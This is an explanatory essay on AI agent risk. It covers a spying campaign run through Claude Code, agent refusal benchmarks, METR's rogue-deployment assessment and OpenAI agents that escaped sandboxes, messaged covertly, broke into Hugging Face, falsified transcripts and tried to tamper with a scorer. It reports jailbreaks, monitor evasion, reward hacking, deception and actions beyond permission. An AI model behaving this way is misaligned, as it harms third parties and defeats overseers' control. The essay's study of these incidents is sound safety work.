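| The fraudster sends 20 false invoices for €2,000 each | Missed until somebody reads the log | Missed, though a limit on steps might interrupt the payments | Caught for the same reason |
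| The agent buys far too much timber from a real supplier, in small orders | Missed until somebody reads the log | Missed | Missed, because the deliveries are real |
| A very capable agent moves money out of the owner's reach so that nobody can stop it | Caught if it asks for approval or a monitor notices in time | Prevented, if regulators identified the system before anyone built it | Caught at this bank, but missed wherever no such check exists |

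A rule that considers earlier steps could also catch the timber orders, for example by requiring the agent to ask the owner once the month's orders exceed twice the usual amount. Approval and logs work better than rules when something unexpected happens, because a person may notice a problem that no rule covers.

For ordinary payments, demanding evidence seems the best of the three proposals because it protects the company even if nobody understands the agent. It would also protect an employee who believed the false invoice. The ban does badly on most of these cases because Cohen and colleagues did not design it for fraud. But it applies before the agent exists, which matters if an agent is capable enough to find a bank or computer that lacks these checks. This helps little until somebody can say which systems the ban covers.

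### What official bodies have adopted

Official bodies have mostly taken up the usage practices. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary framework for agents in January 2026. It advises organizations to restrict the tools and data an agent can reach, give it an identity that can be traced to someone responsible, and require human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. It also warns that people tend to trust a system too much once it has worked well for a while. *Singapore Consensus 2026*, published in July 2026 by Singapore's AI safety institute, lists infrastructure and institutions for agents among its research priorities and has a companion report on managing the risks of agents.

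In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked the public how to protect agents from hijacking, a topic that Shavit and colleagues had left out. In February it announced an initiative on standards for agents and published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents and control what they are authorized to do. None of these first steps set requirements. The Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act includes ways to identify agents among its possible safeguards.

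This guidance is most useful to an organization that wants to keep its own agents under control. It is much less useful against a user who deliberately gives an agent a harmful goal, because that user will approve every step.

No government has adopted the proposed ban on long-term planning agents. The EU uses a similar warning sign, a threshold for training computation, but a developer that crosses it takes on extra duties and may still build the model.

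In some fields, action-based rules predate language-model agents. For most online payments, EU law requires banks to tie the customer's approval to a specific amount and payee, so nobody can use that approval for a different payment. The rule applies whether a person or a program prepared the payment. Few laws require similar approval before an agent deletes a company's database.

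## A spying campaign run through a coding agent (2025)

Requiring an agent to ask for approval protects nobody if the attacker is the one approving. In September 2025, hackers were using Claude Code, a coding agent, to break into organizations' computers and steal information. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, linked them to the Chinese state. The hackers targeted roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

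### What the hackers did and what Claude did

The hackers picked the targets and wrote software that divided each attack into small jobs, assigned them to several copies of Claude and tracked the results. Claude examined the targets' systems, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its intelligence value. The hackers decided when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use the passwords, and which data to take.

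Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In a shorter announcement, Anthropic said that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step. Singapore's framework later recommended much the same arrangement to businesses.

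Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally made up data, reporting passwords that didn't work or presenting public information as an important discovery. The hackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This obstacle may not last, because developers are trying to eliminate these errors for their legitimate customers.

Anthropic's monitoring eventually detected the campaign. Over the next ten days, the company banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations and contacted the authorities. By then, some of the intrusions had succeeded.

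### Doubts about the evidence

Anthropic named none of the victims and published no logs. Within a day, a columnist in SC Media pointed out that companies exposing state espionage usually work with government agencies, and that victims' statements and independent analysis usually support their claims. Security specialist Dan Tentler was among those who doubted that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign*. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told CyberScoop that he could not reveal all the evidence pointing to China.

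The company also had to correct its announcement a day after publishing it. The first version described "thousands of requests per second", but Claude had made thousands of requests, often several per second. The mistake was embarrassing because Anthropic had cited the pace as proof that Claude was working autonomously. Several requests per second is too fast for a person typing, but any simple program can send them that quickly. The pace shows that the hackers had automated the work, but it is weaker evidence of who was making the decisions.

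Live Science reported in *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* that experts also questioned how autonomous the operation had been. The figure of 80 to 90 percent is hard to interpret because Anthropic did not explain how it weighed different kinds of work. Choosing a target, for example, takes a minute but may matter more than hours of searching its network.

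Even so, the central claim is plausible. CyberScoop noted that researchers at New York University had already used a public version of ChatGPT to build a similar system and automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Other respected experts took Anthropic's report as a warning to invest in defence, according to *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (Murray, 2025). The link to China is harder to assess because it rests mainly on evidence Anthropic did not release.

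### Refusals when the model acts

The safeguards on chat assistants assumed that a person asks, the model answers and the person then acts. A refusal interrupts this at the start, and even if the model answers, the person still has to do most of the work. In the spying campaign, the hackers got past Claude's refusals by claiming to be security professionals testing a client's defences. Each small job looked legitimate on its own, and Claude carried out most of the work itself.

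A year earlier, researchers had found that refusals were weaker in agents. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tested models on 110 plainly malicious tasks, such as finding a forger and ordering a fake passport. The models used imitation tools that sent no real emails, and were scored on how much of each task they completed. When no one tried to get around the safeguards, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 85 percent of the tasks, GPT-4o 49 percent and Mistral Large 2 only 1 percent.

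They also rewrote many of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer in text. The table compares how often two models refused each kind. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.

| Model and request | Refused as an agent | Refused as a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct request | 50% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, with a jailbreak | 9% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct request | 89% | 95% |
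| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a jailbreak | 30% | 73% |

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2025) found a larger gap. GPT-4o attempted 12 percent of the harmful requests it was given as a chatbot and 74 percent when it controlled a web browser. After people reworded the requests, it attempted 98 out of 100. These figures count attempts, so they don't show how much damage the agent could have done.

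The most likely explanation is that developers had trained their models to refuse harmful requests mainly in conversations. When Andriushchenko and colleagues added an instruction to refuse malicious requests, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose from 49 to 83 percent. The model could evidently recognize many of the tasks as harmful, but it did not reliably refuse them when it had tools.

Agents should be easier to stop than chatbots in one respect, because an agent that stops halfway leaves the job unfinished, while a chatbot that changes course halfway through an answer may already have given away the dangerous part. But this helps only if the agent stops before it does the harm. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) describes a test in which an agent built on GPT-5.1 posted a spam review and then wrote that it could not help with posting spam. Anyone who judged the agent by its final message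 would have counted this as a refusal.

Newer models do better on some of these tests. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cyber requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but it also wrongly refused more legitimate ones. That September, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as its other recent models, while still helping with ordinary security work.

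Better refusals might not have stopped the spying campaign. The tasks in AgentHarm are openly malicious, but the hackers gave Claude jobs that a real security tester might also request. A model that refused all such jobs would be useless to people who defend computer systems. Anthropic now relies partly on knowing who the customer is. Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. If Anthropic checks applicants carefully, this makes it harder for hackers to succeed by falsely claiming to work for a security firm.

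### Uplift and account monitoring

Claude supplied these hackers with labour. A state's hackers can presumably break into companies without Claude, so uplift in their chance of success is a poor measure of how much it helped them.

Suppose a team working by hand has time to attack 5 targets and gets into 40 percent of them, or two. With an agent, it attacks 30 targets less skilfully and gets into 20 percent, or six. The uplift per target is minus 20 percentage points, but the number of victims triples. A test that gave each participant only one target would make the agent look like a hindrance.

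If an agent does 80 to 90 percent of the work, people do only 10 to 20 percent, so the same team could in principle handle five to ten times as many targets. That estimate is probably too high for the spying campaign, because hackers already automate much of their work and this group relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools. An evaluator could measure the actual gain by recording how many hours of skilled human work each successful intrusion takes, with the agent and with the best existing tools. In June 2026, Anthropic still explained the uplift from its most capable models in terms of "information or advice" that criminals could not find elsewhere, which leaves out most of the help an agent gives.

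Account monitoring worked better, since Anthropic used it to find the campaign. But an agent changes what the company has to look for. One question about making a weapon may be enough to flag a chat user, but in this case the incriminating pattern was spread over many sessions, and the plan connecting them was in the hackers' own software. To find such a pattern, a company has to keep records and compare sessions and accounts over days.

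Anthropic has moved in this direction by keeping business customers' data for 30 days when they use Fable 5, Mythos 5 or later models at least as capable, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from deeplearning.ai. The data helps Anthropic deal with malicious activity, but keeping it reduces privacy for customers with confidential work. Anthropic also monitors only Claude, not models that hackers run on their own machines.

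### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

The spying campaign was misuse, since people chose the targets and wanted the data. But to the victims, it would have looked much the same if Claude had started it. Richard Ngo, who had worked on the question at OpenAI, anticipated such cases in a short talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*. He proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that once AI systems are agents, misusing one mostly means telling it to do something by itself, and everything after that instruction could look the same as misalignment.

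Ngo first argued that the two problems need similar technical work. Monitoring users takes much the same tools as monitoring models. Checking whether a model is hiding its aims resembles checking for a planted backdoor, because in both cases a rare input makes the model behave completely differently. And if one AI system sends another a message that makes it misbehave, that message is a jailbreak, even though no human wrote it.

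His second argument was that the distinction hides differences that matter more to governments. States have built many of the worst weapons and will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, yet people usually treat biological weapons as a problem of terrorists misusing openly released models. Open models might even help defend against states. A misaligned system on a single server is also a different problem from one that a major military uses widely.

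Ngo suggested thinking instead about "misaligned coalitions", groups of people and AI systems that try to seize power by illegitimate means. Outsiders may not know whether the people or the AI systems are in charge, and he thought they usually would not need to. He proposed sorting coalitions by size, because people who fear small groups worry about AI spreading too widely, while those who fear large ones worry about it becoming too concentrated.

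This works well for someone defending a network, because a company under attack has to fix the vulnerability and change its passwords no matter who is responsible. It works less well after the attack, when someone has to decide whom to punish and what to repair.

| After a break-in by an agent | If a person ordered it | If nobody ordered it |
|---|---|---|
| The victim | Shuts the intruder out and repairs the damage | Does the same |
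| The agent's developer | Bans the accounts and looks for others like them | Stops the agent, finds the cause and changes the training or the permissions |
| A court | Asks what the person intended | Asks who failed to take reasonable care |

Intent matters a great deal in law. A hacker who orders a break-in has generally committed a crime, while a customer whose agent breaks in against her wishes may have been careless at most. The remedies also differ. Banning the hackers' accounts removed them from Claude, but banning a customer would not fix a model that might break in again for the next honest one. Making models more obedient can even worsen misuse, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argued. The distinction therefore seems worth keeping for assigning blame and choosing remedies, even if much of the same monitoring can serve both cases.

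The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio and colleagues, also separates malicious use from malfunctions, with systemic risks, such as effects on the labour market, as a third group. It lists cyberattacks under malicious use, and unreliable behaviour and loss of control under malfunctions. Under this scheme, the spying campaign is malicious use regardless of how much of the work Claude did, though the passwords Claude made up were a malfunction. The 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face belongs under malfunctions because no human directed it. Bengio and colleagues also consider the possibility that a person deliberately sets an AI system loose, which would belong under both malicious use and malfunctions.

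### The theft from Binance

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole $6.34 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to Slashdot's *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews* (2026). Eric Schiffer, a commentator, quickly called the theft a sign of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking", Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Binance's account, published on 3 November, gave AI a smaller role, saying the hackers had used a fake job interview, a tampered developer tool and one of the company's internal AI tools, according to Constantin (2026) in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*.

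The operation had begun in June. The interview and some software hidden in an advertisement gave the hackers access to two engineers' computers. On 20 October they used the AI tool to help them reach two more, and they eventually emptied the accounts through an engineer's machine. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, described the rest of the attack as conventional. That part relied on reused passwords and an overly broad permission to deploy software, among other things. "None of it required a model," said Segal, who saw the attack as new because the victim had AI.

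Segal seems right that this was a different problem from the spying campaign. The Binance hackers took over a tool that already had access to the victim's systems, so they did not need an account with an AI company or a false story to get past a model's refusals. If the tool ran on an outside company's model, the activity would have appeared in that company's monitoring as a legitimate customer using its own software. It is still unclear how much the tool contributed, since the hackers already had two engineers' computers and might have reached the others without it.

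The most useful defences here were not specific to AI. Segal advised engineers to run a stranger's code only on a disposable virtual machine, never on a work computer. He also wanted companies to promise not to punish employees who reported a suspicious interview, because an engineer who has been job hunting has a reason to keep quiet. The equivalent precaution for the AI tool is to give it only the access its work requires, which limits what a thief who takes it over can reach.

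## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents (2026)

An AI tool with access to a company's systems can misbehave and do damage even if no thief takes it over. AI companies rely heavily on such tools, and they sometimes use new models internally before releasing them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, assesses the risk from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during one month.

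### Agents inside four companies

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The companies also shared confidential information about how they used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could publish, and then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to veto.

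ARC tested GPT-4 as a single model that OpenAI was preparing to release, while METR examined whole companies and plans to do so again in late 2026. Examining companies suits agents better, because a company can run an agent for months without releasing it. The danger also depends on what the agent can access and how closely people watch it, which a test of the model alone would miss.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. The agents had considerable means, since they could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks, as long as the results were easy to check. They were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent. There was also some evidence of motive. Agents given hard tasks routinely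 acted deceptively or exceeded their permissions to finish, or to appear to have finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done something egregious to gain lasting power.

To judge opportunity, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, played a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. Models at the time still had to write out their reasoning to do anything hard, so a monitor could read the equivalent of those notes.

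METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running once the company made shutting it down a priority. METR expected that to change within months as models improved.

The assessment depended on the companies' goodwill. Any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving its information, so readers would not have known if one had left because of a bad result. METR also acknowledged sometimes leaving out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry than about any one company.

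By the time it appeared, agents at OpenAI were already leaving each other notes.

### From a missing file to a break-in

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The events that led to the attack began with training tasks that were accidentally impossible. OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes, many without internet access, but let them install software from a shared internal package store. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not open. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the store, leaving a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing protein database and left a note in the store asking for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store gradually became a message board, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

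| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Reached the internet through the package store | A team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert led staff to the message board, and those on call advised that the test could continue |
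| 4–7 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Rebuilt the store, which erased the board, and resumed testing |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new board, got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Did not know of the break-in |
| 13–19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems and took control of a research cluster | Stopped the tests after an alert on 19 July, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

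Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July.

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which it must use to retrieve a hidden piece of data called the flag. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Most of the attackers ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest, about 5 percent, ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

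OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organization, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the new board in less than a week. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They divided up the work, and one agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of their assignments.

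The agents got into Hugging Face using previously unknown flaws in its software and login credentials that some of its users had left exposed online. They ran commands on 41 of its servers and copied four private code repositories. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, an analysis by the security company Recorded Future, gives Hugging Face's own findings. Hugging Face recovered traces of about 17,600 actions, most of which had failed. It found no changes to its public models and datasets. The only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, apparently all related to hacking tests.

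### Tasks that no model had solved

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and none of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 percent. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved:

(93 / 198) ÷ (7 / 700) ≈ 47

Many of the unsolved tasks may have no solution. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by the test's creators that 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way, because some flaws don't give an attacker useful access.

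These agents rarely gave up on impossible problems, whereas a person taking an exam would usually move on. Some had enough computing budget to keep trying for days. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes and eventually join the message board.

Most of the agents never found the board. Even if OpenAI started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board were 6 percent of them. But of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, though some only briefly.

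### What training had rewarded

OpenAI blames the attack on four kinds of misalignment: reward hacking, persisting when a task looked impossible, communicating without permission and taking on other agents' goals. It reprinted its old animation of the boat going in circles to illustrate reward hacking. The comparison is fair in that training had reinforced unintended ways of scoring well in both cases, but the boat found its shortcut by trial and error, whereas the agents in July planned theirs and discussed them with each other.

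In one training task, an agent had to publish a post that displayed a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for this. The agent explored its surroundings, found a way to give itself greater control of the machine, and changed the time directly. It earned a positive reward, so training made this kind of behaviour more likely. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the internal model and found that such probing had become more common as training went on.

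The message board probably had a similar origin. OpenAI trains some agents to divide up a job and talk to each other through an official tool. OpenAI thinks the agents generalized from this and improvised other channels when the tool was missing. During the same run, the more serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data between agents, became much more common.

Messages from other agents could also overcome an agent's doubts. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not authorize it to. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and carried on.

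This is fairly good evidence that training reinforced particular habits, much as Turner's account of reward would suggest. But the evidence is retrospective, and OpenAI changed several things at once when it made the internal model. A controlled comparison of flawed and repaired rewards would be more convincing.

The agents also lacked protections that OpenAI gives its customers. After the attack, the company repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in its products, and in some early experiments the agents' tendency to compromise other systems fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI had monitors that read agents' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the comparison somewhat favors the current monitors because OpenAI improved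 its monitoring after studying this attack.

### Trying to fool the scorer

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers to their test. Within hours of setting up the new message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. In the first week, the usual explanation for the attack, including in Fortune (2026), was that the agents wanted those answers.

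The agents could have submitted these calculated flags and received full marks, but they didn't, because they had misunderstood the scoring. After reading the ExploitGym paper, they believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts, the records of their actions, to check that they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up any such check.

The agents spent the next few days trying to get past a check that did not exist. They tried to replace the program they were supposed to attack with a weaker version, falsify their transcripts and interfere with the scoring. Some of these experiments were likely to ruin the attempt of the agent that ran them, so the agents recruited volunteers, preferably ones with little computing budget left, and pressured those that hesitated.

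The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. The agents hoped to find records of other test runs there that would show how the scorer worked. Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour:

| Reason the agent gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records from a private dataset | 89 |
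| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Most agents gave more than one reason. An AI system classified the main motive as understanding the scorer for about 60 percent of agents and finding solutions or records for about 30 percent. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Most of the agents were probably trying mainly to understand the scorer, but the early reports were not entirely wrong. OpenAI's account still lists looking up solutions online as a main cause.

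The difference matters for prevention, because better protection for the answers would not have stopped agents that already had them. It also matters for the older debate about whether agents trained by reward will try to seize control of that reward, as Cohen and colleagues feared and Turner doubted. These agents reasoned at length about how they would be scored and tried to tamper with the scoring, neither of which the boat could do. This gives the older argument some support, but it falls short of Cohen's scenario because the agents were trying to pass one test and made no plans to stay in control of the scoring afterwards.

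### How well the two threat pictures fit

The agent-centred picture fits much of what happened. Nobody at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. The agents collected credentials, computers and internet access because these would help with almost any approach to their tasks, much as Bostrom's argument about intermediate goals predicts. When Hugging Face shut them out, they went back to breaking into OpenAI's package store.

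The agents also often recognized that they were exceeding their instructions. One decided to continue after reasoning that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it."

The agents used deception too. Some gave harmless-sounding descriptions to malicious changes they proposed to Hugging Face's code. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained at least one false entry, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this kind, but could not rule out better-hidden examples. OpenAI wrote that none of the tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Yet Wijk and colleagues found the false entries in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The two reports may be describing different records, but it is worth finding out whether they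 are before anyone relies on either kind to supervise agents.

The strongest form of the agent-centred picture, in which a coherent AI system pursues a lasting goal at humanity's expense, fits the attack much less well. The agents' original goal was to pass a hacking test. Nearly all their deception targeted automatic systems, and the investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people. Several agents also gave up their own chance of success so that others could learn something, whereas Bostrom's agent would protect itself.

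The group may have been the real agent, with its members expendable, but it was badly organized. Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to pause. One announced a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to object. After days of this, the agents had not found a general way past the scorer they imagined, and OpenAI reported no improvement in their test score.

Some agents refused to take part. One concluded that the activity was malicious and that it should stay away. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access), but it did not object to getting data from Hugging Face directly. Such objections rarely limited what the agents did overall. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that they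 had no way to alert anyone, which suggests that developers should give agents a way to do so.

The incident is also hard to classify as loss of control in the strict sense that Bengio and colleagues use. OpenAI's agents acted for days without anyone directing them, but the company could stop the tests once it noticed. Cleaning up took longer because OpenAI had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. On 29 July, it also found and shut down another version from the internal model's family, six days after staff reported that all of that family's work had stopped.

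METR's conclusion from May therefore held up fairly well. The agents gained a foothold without permission, but they could not keep it once OpenAI made removing them a priority. They were not quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense, since OpenAI had started them and knew they were running, though it did not know what they were doing.

The assistant-centred picture explains less of the attack. No user asked for it, nobody acted on a harmful answer, and OpenAI never planned to release the model that carried out most of it. Controls on release would have come too late. OpenAI had removed safeguards to run a dangerous-capability evaluation, which is one of the main precautions in that picture. But some tools built for assistants would probably have helped, including the product instructions that reduced the behaviour in later experiments. OpenAI also expects criminals to use groups of agents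 like these on purpose, which would be misuse.

### A warning shot or a governance failure

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. According to *The Hugging Face Incident*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, early language models could answer prompts but could not carry out complex tasks. Companies then trained them to succeed at tasks, which brought back the older danger of AI systems pursuing goals in unintended ways. The essay presents the attack as a textbook example of this danger.

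Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, was more pessimistic in a personal post. She wrote that, compared with the reward hacks known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. In her takeover scenario, agents first set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company. They then recruit newer models, weaken the company's monitoring, and gain control as the company hands over more of its work. She expected agents to be able to take the first step within about six months. She also feared that the next group would hide its actions better, so people might not get another warning this clear.

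"More than halfway" is an impression rather than a measurement, and Cotra's scenario requires agents that want to stay in control. These agents showed no sign of wanting this. Her point about hiding is stronger. The agents falsified records to fool an automatic scorer, and the same methods could mislead a person who relied on those records.

Recorded Future agrees it was significant that the agents could carry out an attack by themselves, but is more concerned about the lack of controls. If OpenAI had to switch off safeguards to measure what the agents could do, it should have isolated them more strictly and set the test to stop automatically when they crossed a boundary. Most of the agents' techniques were familiar from human attacks. Recorded Future found no sign that the agents had developed human-like intent or a malicious objective of their own, but it also rejected the idea that the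 attack was just a harmless laboratory accident. Recorded Future sells security services, so it has an interest in treating this as a security problem, but OpenAI's own timeline supports much of its case.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. On 27 June, staff found the message board and let the test continue. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken over the package store, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs.

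Its technical report nevertheless calls the attack an "outlier scenario" that involved a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. This label is hard to reconcile with the rest of the report, which shows all three occurring together in May. It also fits poorly with the term "warning shot", since a warning is useful only if something similar could happen again.

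The two readings are compatible. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, Hugging Face would have been safe, though the agents would still have tried to cheat. The weak sandbox would also have done no harm if the agents had stopped when their tasks proved impossible. OpenAI is now working on both problems. It is training models to recognize broken tasks and stop safely, and it expects staff to pause the activity when a monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

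The governance reading seems more useful for preventing a repeat in the near future, because people had several chances to stop these tests and did not. But isolation has to work against every new model. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and believed it was secure, but the agents escaped by finding flaws nobody knew about.

### What the investigators could check

Three outside researchers produced most of the independent evidence about the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI decided what they could investigate. Their work was limited to seven agreed questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. It left out the message boards in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the safeguards and the company's response. The researchers could therefore say very little about whether OpenAI had managed the agents badly, and the public evidence on that comes mainly from OpenAI.

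Wijk and colleagues spent six days on OpenAI's premises. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. OpenAI could remove any confidential information from their report, and it limited them to 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

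OpenAI became more forthcoming when the investigators pressed it. They first had about 285 transcripts, which turned out to contain only around 30 percent of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI gave them many more, for a total of about 1,300. To check whether this set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for six more, so the records seem nearly complete for the dates they studied.

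The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The model made errors and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was malicious. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have noticed. Their counts of the agents' motives are therefore rough, and may understate how bad those motives were.

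Forlini noted that OpenAI's report did not include the prompt it had given the agents. Wijk and colleagues described some of the instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that it would fail if it used any other method. The agents therefore cheated even though they had been told not to.

The investigators also acknowledged a conflict of interest. METR depends on good relations with AI companies, and they knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They said these concerns had affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions.

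## American bills and lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack (2026)

The outside researchers who investigated the attack saw only what OpenAI agreed to show them. A state can compel a company to hand over records, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026 and sued it less than seven weeks later. The complaint alleges that OpenAI had acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

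By then California and New York had passed laws on frontier AI, and members of Congress were drafting federal ones. Some of these rules apply only when a company releases a model, which is too late if an agent does damage during testing.

### What state law already covered

California passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists the three ways the law says a model could contribute to such harm: by giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, by autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft, or by evading the control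 of its developer or user.

SB 53 therefore addressed the dangers of both assistants and agents ten months before the attack. Help with weapons is a danger of assistants, while the other two routes involve an agent. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) excludes harm from a model combined with other software only if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, so a developer could hardly blame the surrounding software for an action the model chose.

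The law also covers models used only inside the company. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act also covers internal use. It was signed in December 2025 and amended in March 2026 to match California's law more closely. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that developers must manage the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. Both laws apply mainly to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to ML Strategies. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

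SB 53 was in force in July, but it may not have required OpenAI to report the attack. A California Assembly analysis lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three involve death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk, and the attack caused no harm on that scale. Loss of control, for instance, counts only if it kills or injures someone. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to bring out that behaviour. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that the deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

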